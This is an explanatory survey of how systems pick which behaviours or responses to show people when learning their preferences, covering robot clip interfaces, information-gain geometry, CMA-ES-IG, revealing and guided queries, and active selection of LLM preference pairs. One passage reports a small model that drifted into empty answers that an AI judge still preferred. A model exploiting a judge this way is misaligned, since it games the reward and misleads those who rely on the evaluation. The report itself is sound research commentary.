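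Kompatscher and colleagues call comparing methods with equal numbers of preferences unrealistic, since grouping is meant to yield more preferences for the same effort. But the main test didn't measure effort either. It allowed 400 comparisons per method, whether each one involved 2 clips or as many as 16.

Comparing groups led to slightly fewer mistakes than comparing single behaviours, because errors in judging individual clips partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of eight clips is about 35% as large as the error in a single clip. A consistent error, such as always ignoring posture, doesn't cancel out.

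### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Ten experts, each with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, taught Hopper to move to the right, once with the interactive interface and once with ordinary pairwise comparison. After half an hour of training, they gave feedback with each interface for seven rounds of three minutes, and the system retrained its models between rounds. The researchers varied which interface came first. They asked participants to follow the system's suggestions about two thirds of the time when using the interactive interface.

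| | Interactive groups | Single pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average preferences in 21 minutes | 381 | 204 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Average reward of the final policy | 1,043 | 648 |

The ten experts produced 86.7% more preferences with the interactive interface than with pairs, and nine of them produced more individually. But the 381 preferences are apparently pairs the system derived from group judgements, so the experts probably made far fewer than 381 decisions. The simulation with equal numbers also suggests that a derived pair can be less informative than one judged separately. The 86.7% therefore probably overstates how much more the system learned.

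The lower error rate is encouraging, because one wrong choice between groups can produce several wrong pairs. The difference is small, though, and Kompatscher and colleagues don't report a significance test for it. They suggest further research into when outliers make groupwise comparison less accurate.

The average reward was 60.9% higher with the interactive interface, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance because only ten people took part. The interactive interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten cases. If the two interfaces were equally good, there would be about a 17% chance of it doing so in at least seven. It also produced the top four policies, one of which earned over 2,500. In a news item, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) describes the improvement as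 "up to 60%", but the figure is a difference between averages, and some people did much better or worse.

Nine experts gave more preferences with the interactive interface, but only seven experts got a better policy from it. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that those who gave more preferences without getting a better policy didn't fit the interface into how they worked and gave less valuable feedback.

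Participants rated the interactive interface higher for efficiency and usefulness but lower for ease of use. One said it took several rounds to get used to. The expert who trained the best robot found it "more cognitively demanding" than pairwise comparison, although it let him choose better videos. Another preferred pairwise comparison because it offered only three options. Several participants liked seeing the whole pool and their earlier choices, and nine felt they had more control.

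It's unclear from the study which part of the interface helped, because the overview, the groups and the record of past choices were tested together. Testing the overview with ordinary pairs would have separated the effects of the first two. Participants chose their own comparisons only about a third of the time, so much of the benefit may have come from the suggested groups. They were also experts with a clear written rule for judging good hopping. Newcomers may find the chart harder to use. People without a rule might gain more from seeing what the robot can do.

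### How many behaviours fit

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round. They didn't test pools of different sizes, so this is practical advice rather than a measured limit. On a ring 20 centimetres across, each of 200 behaviours takes up 1.8 degrees, or about 3 millimetres. With 2,000 behaviours, each would be about 0.3 millimetres wide and almost impossible to click. The number of distances between pairs of behaviours would also rise from 19,900 to nearly 2 million.

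CLRVis fits 2,000 states on its map, but each is a still image that appears as soon as the mouse is over its point. In the ring, people can't see anything about a behaviour until they select its segment. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest showing a few typical behaviours for each group, and one of the experts proposed a preview that plays on hover. Either would probably help people navigate the pool, but the ring still wouldn't fit more behaviours.

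The system could also sample 200 behaviours from a larger pool, but the person would no longer see all of it. If only one of 2,000 clips showed crawling, a random sample of 200 would miss it 90% of the time.

In 2026, Shi compiled what he calls a preliminary list of six feedback interfaces, three for robots and other agents and three for language models. The three for agents are ordinary pairwise comparison, CLRVis and interactive groupwise comparison. He says the last uses t-SNE, although he and his colleagues had tested t-SNE and chosen hierarchical clustering instead. CLRVis and interactive groupwise comparison differ in how they sample behaviour, whether they show stills or clips, whether they use a map or a tree, and how they turn judgements into pairs. The 2025 experiments didn't compare the two, so they don't show which of these differences matter.

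## Should the candidates also show the person what the system has learned?

Even when an interface shows the whole pool, a person may not be able to tell whether her answers are having any effect. Kompatscher and colleagues' interface deliberately hides the predicted rewards, and an ordinary pairwise interface shows only the next two clips, so she has to judge the system's progress by its questions. If Walker staggers as badly in query 30 as in query 3, she will probably conclude that the system has learned nothing, even if the reward model can now predict most of her answers.

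Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving through Interaction* that choosing queries by information gain causes this problem, and that the problem doesn't go away as the system learns.

### Why the clips don't get better

Their argument applies to a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of a behaviour's features. Suppose every possible behaviour is a point in a ball of radius 1, and the person's weights are an arrow of length 1 from the centre. The best behaviour is at the tip of the arrow and has a reward of 1. The worst is at the opposite point on the surface and has a reward of −1. Every behaviour on the flat slice through the centre at right angles to the arrow has a reward of zero.

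Information gain favours pairs whose answer the system can't predict but the person can give reliably. The first requirement means that the current estimate of the weights, $\hat{w}$, should give both clips the same reward:

$$\hat{w} \cdot \big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big) = 0$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of a clip's features. Two excellent walks could meet the first requirement. The second causes the trouble, because answers are most reliable when the clips are far apart. Two clips that both have a reward of $h$ can be at most $2\sqrt{1-h^2}$ apart, which is 1.2 when $h$ is 0.8 and 2 when $h$ is zero. The most informative pair is therefore at opposite ends of the slice with zero reward.

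If the estimate gives speed and posture equal weight, such a pair might be a fast forward fall and an upright walk backwards. Each does well on one and badly on the other, so neither looks like progress.

More answers make this worse, because the better clip's true reward tends to fall as the estimate improves. That reward can be at most 0.87 when the estimate is 60° away from the true weights, and at most 0.17 when it is 10° away. The other clip has the same reward with a minus sign, so the average is always zero.

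The problem matters most when a system searches a fixed collection of varied behaviours. In Christiano and colleagues' training loop, the pool should improve, so even randomly chosen clips would show some progress. If the pool contains only good walks, the most informative pair will be two good walks. This simple geometry doesn't apply when the reward model is a neural network, although it may still be hard to find clips that are both distinct and good.

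### Searching near the best behaviour so far

Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general search method that only needs a ranking of the options it tries. One round works as follows:

1. The system draws many points from a bell-shaped cloud in the space of features. The cloud has a centre and a width in each direction.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the points into as many clusters as there are clips to show.
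3. The person sees the behaviour at the centre of each cluster. If the system can only show recorded behaviours, it uses the recording closest to each centre.
4. She ranks them.
5. The system updates its estimate of her weights, using the Plackett–Luce model. It also moves the cloud towards the behaviours she ranked highly and widens it in directions that are likely to lead to better ones.

Plain CMA-ES skips the clustering and shows random points from the cloud. Most of these are near the middle, so they can look alike and be hard to rank. The cluster centres are further apart.

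Despite the "IG" in its name, the method never calculates information gain. The clustering replaces only the part of the formula that favours distinct clips, and the method has no step that selects for answers that are hard to predict. Skipping the information gain calculation makes it much faster. With 32 features, it chose a query in 5 milliseconds, while maximising information gain took more than 6 seconds.

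Dennler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated people, who each ranked four behaviours 30 times. In the table, alignment measures how closely the estimated weights match the true ones in direction (1 is perfect), and quality is the average true reward of the behaviours shown. Both are averages over the whole session.

| Features | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Alignment: plain CMA-ES | Alignment: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: plain CMA-ES | Quality: information gain |
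|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Information gain learned the weights significantly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with 4 and 8 features, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 and 32. Dennler and colleagues point out that search methods like CMA-ES often do better than the alternatives above about ten dimensions. Another possible reason is that the most informative query gets harder to find as the number of features grows, in which case the problem would be the search and not information gain itself. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

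The quality of the clips differed much more than the accuracy did. The zeros for information gain are what the geometry predicts.

The pattern for quality was the same on four more realistic tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, and designing a robot's face and voice. CMA-ES-IG's average quality was between 0.47 and 0.66, and information gain's was never above 0.01. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 less accurate than the other methods on every task. This is doubtful for the voice task, because the gap in alignment is 0.05 in their main table but 0.015 in their appendix.

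### What 14 people noticed

Dennler and colleagues then asked 14 university students, aged 19 to 32, to teach two real robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. The other was Blossom, a small tabletop robot that moved its head to express happiness, sadness or anger. The students tried all three methods on each robot without knowing the methods' names. They ranked three behaviours at a time, a number the researchers chose with working memory in mind, and could keep one earlier behaviour in a "Favorite" box for reference.

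| | CMA-ES-IG | Plain CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Teaching was easy | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall preference, from 0 to 2 | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better than both plain CMA-ES and information gain on perceived adaptation and overall preference. It was also significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. The paper gives the rating scale as 0 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another, so the differences between methods are more useful than the scores.

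Showing better behaviours doesn't seem to be enough for people to notice an improvement. In the simulations, plain CMA-ES showed far better behaviours than information gain did, but the students didn't find it significantly more adaptive ($p = 0.80$). If the behaviours look alike, an improvement from one round to the next may be hard to see.

The students may well have preferred a method that learned slightly less. The study couldn't measure accuracy because nobody knew their true preferences, but the behaviours had only four features for the arm and six for Blossom, and information gain was more accurate in that range in the simulations. A person who can see progress might answer more carefully or keep going for longer, which could easily make up the difference, but the study didn't test this.

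A simpler solution would be to keep the questions the same and show the system's progress separately. The interface had a button that played the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. It was available with all three methods, but the students still preferred CMA-ES-IG. Showing progress separately might have had more effect if the system had played that behaviour automatically after every few answers.

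### When the best recommendation is also the best question

CMA-ES-IG treats showing good behaviours and asking informative questions as separate goals. But *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proved that under certain conditions the same set of options is best for both. The paper is about systems that recommend products, such as an online shop that shows a customer several cameras and learns from the one she picks.

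A set of options $S$ then has two values. As a recommendation, it is worth the expected value of the option she picks:

$$\text{EUS}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x)\,\text{EU}(x \mid x \text{ picked})$$

As a question, it is worth the expected value of the best single recommendation the system can make once it knows her pick:

$$\text{EPU}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x)\,\text{EU}^*(x \text{ picked})$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that she picks $x$, $\text{EU}$ is the expected value of an option to her, and $\text{EU}^*$ is the expected value of the best option available. According to the theorem, a set with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU.

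*On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the full proof, which has two main steps. First, a set used as a question is worth at least as much as the same set used as a recommendation, because the system can always recommend the option she picks. Second, any set can be turned into a new one by replacing each option with whatever the system would recommend if she picked it. The new set used as a recommendation is worth at least as much as the old set used as a question, because she can now choose whichever of those recommendations suits her best. No question can therefore be worth more than the best recommendation set, since this replacement would turn it into an even better recommendation set.

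The replacement step is also a quick way to find good questions. The system starts with any set and repeats the step until nothing changes. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report that this took 0.05 seconds with 506 products, compared with two weeks to find the best question by calculating EPU exactly. However, the quick method can stop at a set that isn't the best one.

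The theorem assumes that the person always picks the option she values most, that the number of options is fixed, and that only the next recommendation counts, so the system doesn't plan several questions ahead. A question's value is how much it improves that recommendation, not how precisely the system learns her weights. The result still holds, with a small change, if she picks each wrong option with the same small probability. If she makes mistakes as in the Bradley–Terry model, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question, but the proof limits how far off it can be.

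These assumptions explain why the theorem doesn't contradict Dennler and colleagues' results. Suppose a system has nearly finished learning. Two equally likely sets of weights remain, each 10° from the current estimate, and the person's ideal behaviour would have a reward of 10. If the system asks nothing more, its best choice has an expected reward of 9.85. It can ask the person to compare the ideal behaviours for the two sets of weights, or the far-apart pair with the highest information gain.

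| | Two ideal behaviours | Far-apart pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the better clip | 10 | 1.7 |
| Expected reward after her answer, without mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers under Bradley–Terry | 65% | 97% |
| Information gain | 0.06 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Expected reward after her answer, with mistakes | 9.86 | 9.98 |

If she makes no mistakes, either answer settles which weights are right, so the two questions are equally useful. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the best questions is also a good recommendation, so a rule that scores questions only by what the system learns can still choose the far-apart pair.

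When the person can make mistakes, the far-apart pair becomes the better question, because the two ideal behaviours are so close in value that her choice between them is often a guess. But the far-apart pair improves the final behaviour by only 0.12 out of 10, even though it gives about 13 times as much information. Most of that information is about differences in the weights that hardly affect what the robot should do. Ellis and colleagues raised this objection to information gain in general.

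So when people make mistakes, there is a trade-off between good clips and informative answers, but it can be small near the end of learning. CMA-ES-IG is a compromise between the two pairs in the example, since its clips are good but further apart than the two ideals.

A good set of options is immediately valuable to a customer because she can buy the camera she picks, whereas a good clip gives a person teaching Walker only some evidence that the robot is learning.

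### Questions that show which parts a robot has learned

A good clip shows that a robot has learned something, but not which parts of the task it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't. Someone watching will reasonably assume that the robot hasn't learned where to stack the dishes either.

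To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what a person will infer from its questions. Habibian and colleagues first summarise what the robot has learned. For each plausible reward function, the system finds the best trajectory, then works out the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature across these trajectories. A small $\sigma$ means that the robot has settled on how to handle that feature. The two clips in a question $Q$ have an average $\mu_Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ as well, and the model assumes that people expect the two to match:

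$$P(Q \mid \mu, \sigma) \propto e^{-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - (\mu, \sigma) \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the robot has settled on a stacking distance of 0, and its plausible carrying heights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question that shows heights of 0.2 and 0.8, with both paths stacking the dishes correctly, matches what the robot has learned perfectly and scores 1. If the second path instead leaves its dishes 0.8 away from the stack, the score falls to 0.73. The model multiplies the scores of the last few questions, so three misleading questions like this in a row score 0.38.

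The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

$$\text{information gain} + \lambda \times \text{probability that the person infers correctly what it has learned}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. Information gain falls towards zero as the answers accumulate, provided the person is consistent and doesn't change her mind. The second term therefore becomes more important over time. Early questions mostly gather information, and later ones mostly show what the robot has learned.

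In simulations with a robot arm and a car, this combination taught the robot as quickly as information gain did, and it taught the simulated person as much about the robot as questions chosen only for that purpose. Questions chosen only for information gain taught the person no more than random questions did. But the simulated people interpreted questions using the same formula the robot used to choose them, so these results mostly show that the two goals are compatible, not that real people make these inferences.

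Habibian and colleagues tested that with 50 people online, who watched sets of three questions from a robot arm and rated how well it had learned each of three preferences. The participants correctly identified what the robot was still uncertain about. All the questions came from the revealing method, so this survey doesn't show whether people would have learned less from ordinary ones. In a second survey of 50 people, it made no significant difference whether the robot revealed what it had learned about every preference at once or one at a time, though the result could differ with more than three preferences.

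The comparison with information gain comes from two small in-person studies. In the first, ten people each taught a Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects by answering eight questions per task. They found the combined method's questions significantly easier to answer and more revealing, but saw no significant difference in the behaviour the robot learned. The significance tests appear to treat several answers from each person as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

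The second study, with ten new people, tested whether this understanding was useful. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen by information gain, participants were unsure about everything, including the preferences the robot had learned. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the right shelf and position but not the right cup.

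In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With information gain, participants never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined method, they stopped after about six. This reduction of about half is much larger than most selection rules achieve, and it happened because people knew when to stop, not because the robot learned faster.

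### Telling people what to look at

Some of Habibian and colleagues' participants said they didn't know what to focus on when one path had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly. With their targeted queries, Merker and colleagues address this by telling the person what to focus on. The robot in their coffee example starts from a few demonstrations, and an earlier method by the same group detects which features the person taught well. The new method uses this diagnosis both to correct the robot's starting estimate (the *informed prior*) and to write the explanation.

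To build the informed prior, the system first fits a bell curve to the weights that the demonstrations support. It then edits the curve according to how well the person taught each feature:

- If she taught it well, the system keeps the estimate from the demonstrations.
- If she taught it poorly, the system discards the estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- If the feature seems irrelevant to the task, the system assumes that its weight is close to zero. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature matters, and the more votes against it, the stronger this assumption is.

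The second edit helps because careless demonstrations can mislead the robot. If the person ignored a bystander, the robot may have passed close to him by chance. The system might then estimate the weight on distance from the bystander as −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the true weight is 0.5. That estimate is seven standard deviations from the truth, so the person's first few answers would go towards correcting it. Once the system discards the estimate, most of its remaining uncertainty is about the bystander, so if it chooses pairs by information gain, it will pick ones that differ in that distance without any special rule.

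Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features in simulation. On average, the informed prior led to 13.0% more reward after five queries, and 11.3% more after ten, than standard active learning, which keeps the estimates from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one scene, where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and had not learned to keep away from a person or to avoid pointing the utensil at them. If the system wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded a good estimate and started from a worse one.

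The explanation is a short message, shown before the queries, that names the feature to focus on. Merker and colleagues tested the prior and the explanation, separately and together, with 12 people. Each person answered ten queries for two coffee-carrying tasks under all four conditions. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table.

| | Workload, from 0 to 100 | Average preference rank, from 1 to 4 |
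|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and using both worked best. The explanation also significantly reduced the workload and made the queries easier to answer and understand. It didn't significantly change whether people felt the queries covered the important parts of the task. People tended to rank the explanation higher, but the differences in rank could be due to chance ($p = 0.23$).

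The study tested the method in favourable conditions, because the system was told which feature was poorly taught and the demonstrations came from a program, not the participants. The results therefore show how much a correct explanation can help, but not how often a real system would give one.

Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering queries was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on the same scale), but the difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

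### How guidance can distort an answer

Participants disagreed about whether they wanted guidance. One found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" after learning what it was unsure about. Another preferred to balance the features alone, and a third didn't know how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others.

The simulations suggest that the third participant had a point. When the demonstrations had taught all but one feature well, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse with further queries. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so raising one can force another down. Suppose the laptop starts with a weight of 0.8 and the answers raise the bystander's weight to 0.8. The laptop's weight then has to fall to 0.6 or less, although nobody has said that the laptop matters less. Each new answer is only about the bystander, so none can correct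 the balance between the two. Merker and colleagues suggest explaining more features as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this with people.

A second problem arises if the person doesn't follow the instruction completely. Once the robot has asked her to focus on the bystander, the system assumes she ignores everything else, so it may choose clips that also differ in other ways. The robot might stay further from the bystander in one clip and further from the laptop in the other. If she cares more about the laptop, she may pick the second clip, and the system will count her choice as evidence that the robot should move closer to the bystander. Favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature, as Bıyık and colleagues suggest, would reduce this risk.

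The instruction can also influence what she says she wants. Asking about one feature implies that it matters. Someone who doesn't mind how close the robot comes to a bystander still has to pick a clip, and may pick the one that seems more responsible. The user study couldn't detect this because the researchers told participants to keep the mug away from the person and scored their answers against that goal. Any push towards keeping the mug away therefore counted as an improvement.

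Even without a written message, the choice of clips can narrow her judgement. If CMA-ES-IG's cloud settles around Walker's crawl, she will see better and better crawls and may well be pleased with the progress without ever seeing an upright step. Habibian and colleagues' method can cause a similar problem. If a few mistaken answers have taught the robot to put the dishes on the wrong shelf, its later questions will show two paths that both end there. She can see the mistake, which is better than having it hidden, but neither path corrects it and "I don't know" doesn't describe the problem. She needs some way to reject both clips or to demonstrate the right shelf herself.

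## What changes when the candidates are texts or images?

Every clip of Walker shows an attempt at the same task, so a person can compare any clip with any other. A language model gets a new task with every *prompt*, the text that a user sends it, and there is little point in comparing *responses* to different prompts, such as a recipe and an apology. A system that learns from comparisons of text therefore has to choose both the prompts and which responses to show for each one.

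### Prompts and responses

The prompts determine which situations the reward model learns about. If they are all about cooking, no choice of responses can show what people want from an answer to a medical question. Some prompts also leave little to compare, such as "What is the capital of France?", to which ten responses will probably be very similar.

A pool of candidate texts or images can be far larger than a pool of robot clips. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses about 60,000 prompts and collects responses to each from 30 language models. This gives 435 possible pairs per prompt and about 26 million in total, compared with 19,900 for a pool of 200 clips.

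Melikidze and colleagues use every prompt once and choose only which two responses to compare. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) draws 500 prompts at random in each round, then selects comparisons from a random 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs of responses, so one prompt may supply several comparisons and another none. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first selects the prompts for which the language model's own responses are least predictable.

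Responses can also go out of date. *ActiveDPO* (2025) generates new ones with the latest version of the language model, for much the same reason that Walker's training loop needs new clips. If the model learns only from its old responses, it has no examples of anything better.

### InstructGPT's rankings

Labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

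According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled these pairs into the training data as if they were independent. If a prompt has nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model is trained on the same text eight times in one pass through the data and can start to memorise it. A prompt with nine responses would also count six times as much as a prompt with four.

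The researchers therefore kept each prompt's pairs together, as mentioned earlier, and averaged their penalties:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward of a response, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. Each prompt now has the same weight, however many responses people ranked. Unlike Plackett–Luce, the formula still treats the pairs within a ranking as separate choices.

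### Covering the directions that are uncertain

With millions of possible pairs, a selection rule has to be quick to calculate. Several recent methods use one from *optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics for deciding which measurements to take.

Suppose a person values detail and warmth in a response, and the system has to learn how much weight she gives to each. Her choice between two responses gives information about the weights only along the direction in which the responses differ. If both are equally warm, the system learns nothing from her choice about how much she values warmth. A good set of comparisons therefore includes differences in every direction in which the weights are still uncertain.

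Let $x$ be the list of differences between two responses, one number per feature, and let $p$ be the predicted probability that she picks the first. The *Fisher information* of the comparison, which measures how much one answer narrows down the weights, is

$$p(1-p)\,x x^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the answer is a toss-up, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. If $\Sigma$ describes the current uncertainty about the weights, the *D-optimal* rule picks the pair with the highest value of

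$$\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top \Sigma\, x\big)$$

This pair should shrink the region of plausible weights the most, as Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain.

Suppose the system estimates a weight of 1 for detail, with a variance of 0.1, and a weight of 0 for warmth, with a variance of 1. The estimate for detail is fairly certain, while the one for warmth is very uncertain. The table lists four pairs the system could show to a person.

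| How the first response differs | Detail | Warmth | Chance she picks it | $x^\top \Sigma\, x$ | Plausible region shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed | 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Warmer | 0 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 29.3% |
| Almost identical | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| Much more detailed, and warmer | 3 | 2 | 95% | 4.9 | 9.5% |

The rule picks the second pair. A rule that favoured only pairs predicted to be near 50/50 would rank the near-copies just as high, and one that favoured only large differences in uncertain directions would pick the last pair, whose answer the system can already predict.

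The rule also discourages repetition. After one answer to the second pair, the variance of the warmth weight falls to 0.5. If the estimate hasn't changed, a similar question would shrink the region by 18%, and the one after that by 13%. Two related rules, *A-optimal* (which reduces the average variance) and *E-optimal* (which reduces the variance in the most uncertain direction), would choose the same pair here. When beliefs about the weights form a bell curve, D-optimal selection is close to choosing by information gain.

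Nobody has a short list of features for real text. Shen and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers that the reward model computes just before its final step. This makes the calculation fast enough to pick a pair while someone waits. But these features change with every round of training, because the network does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with the textbook, notes that such rules for choosing pairs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are.

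### Selection against random choice

Stanford's slides say that well-chosen comparisons can cut annotation costs by 80%, but give no source for the figure. Results from experiments with language models are much less consistent.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection strategies on two collections of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used responses from three language models and asked for between 125 and 1,000 labels per round. The D-optimal rule and a version that also counts earlier comparisons made better use of the same number of labels than the other six strategies and gave steadier results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results further.

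Other reward models supplied all the labels. This matters most for one of the paper's more surprising results, that every strategy usually learned faster when it could compare responses to different prompts. A reward model can compare a recipe with an apology because it scores any text on a single scale, but a person might just pick the topic she finds more interesting.

Melikidze and colleagues also used AI labels. A large language model scored each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the response with the higher average counted as preferred. They used each set of chosen pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to *fine-tune* a language model, which means adjusting it directly. They fine-tuned with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reward model. The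 table shows the improvement over the untrained starting point on standard tests. They treat differences below 0.008 in the first results column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may each be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
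| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues' own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, each produced a better fine-tuned model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed more chosen pairs, about 40,000, to match the full collection without active selection. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in fine-tuning came from one of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how much people would like the responses.

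Choosing the most uncertain comparison, the idea behind much of the work on robots, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about as well for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works best when a strong response is paired with a clearly weaker one. In support of this, the best fine-tuned model came from DeltaQwen, which uses no labels and simply assumes that the large model's response is better. The gains in fine-tuning therefore seem to come mostly from what the pairs contain and much less from the judge's answers. People should also find pairs with a clear difference in quality easier to judge, though this study had no human annotators.

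Oh and colleagues found, more discouragingly, that their active method had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. The method first selected prompts with unpredictable responses, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. They trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples per setting, drawn from Anthropic's two collections and from UltraFeedback, the main source of Melikidze and colleagues' prompts. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, one small model beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs, but only 66% after training on selected ones. Selection also took about 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random choice. That delay is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers almost instantly, but it matters less when people take a minute over each pair.

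The active method did help in one respect. On harmlessness, random selection sometimes badly damaged a small model, Gemma-2B. Its average score on general tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges. When the active method chose the pairs, the score barely changed. These averages come from three runs that differed widely.

DRTS and the method Oh and colleagues tested both look for large gaps in quality, so that aim can't explain their different results. The difference probably comes partly from the pools of responses. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the output of 30 models of very different sizes, which offers plenty of good and bad responses. Oh and colleagues chose from several responses by the same model, which are more likely to be similar in quality. They think such responses already suit the model's current stage of training, so choosing among them adds little.

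AI judges also make these results harder to interpret. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, but the judge still preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

The largest claimed saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method trained on 200,000. But it also updates the language model as answers arrive and adds a small positive amount to every training signal, so the tenfold saving isn't due to selection alone. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving with a million labels.

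Selection can also fail by repeatedly picking similar comparisons. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025), AI judges ranked 1,056 stories. A rule based on uncertainty did much worse than random selection when it chose 100 or 400 comparisons at a time, because the batches lacked variety.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used human labels, but for detecting hate speech on TikTok rather than for learning preferences. Four selection methods performed about as well as random selection, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, whether people or AI models supplied the labels. In one comparison, 25,000 AI labels costing $29 produced a better classifier than 530 actively selected human labels costing $44 in three cases out of four.

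### When a label costs a cent

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference label costs about $1.30. An AI-labelled example costs about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including the cost of writing the responses. To match AI labelling on helpfulness for the same money, a selection rule would have to make each human label as useful as about 130 AI labels, a far larger gain than Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving.

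Human and AI labels aren't equally useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models on human or AI preferences at matched budgets of $100 to $1,000. On helpfulness, training on AI preferences worked at least as well as training on human ones at every budget. Two of the three models trained on human preferences caught up on helpfulness, but only with 10,000 labels at an estimated cost of $13,000, and none caught up on summaries. An AI judge scored the results, which may favour models trained on AI preferences. Banerjee and colleagues also didn't actively select the comparisons that people labelled.

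Human answers are harder to replace when the system needs to learn one person's taste, because a general AI judge has no information about it. Choosing the questions carefully is then more valuable, because only that person can answer them.

### Learning one person's taste in images

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, apply the same statistics to a program that draws images from written prompts. Their method, ED-PBRL, designs the prompts themselves instead of choosing from a finished pool:

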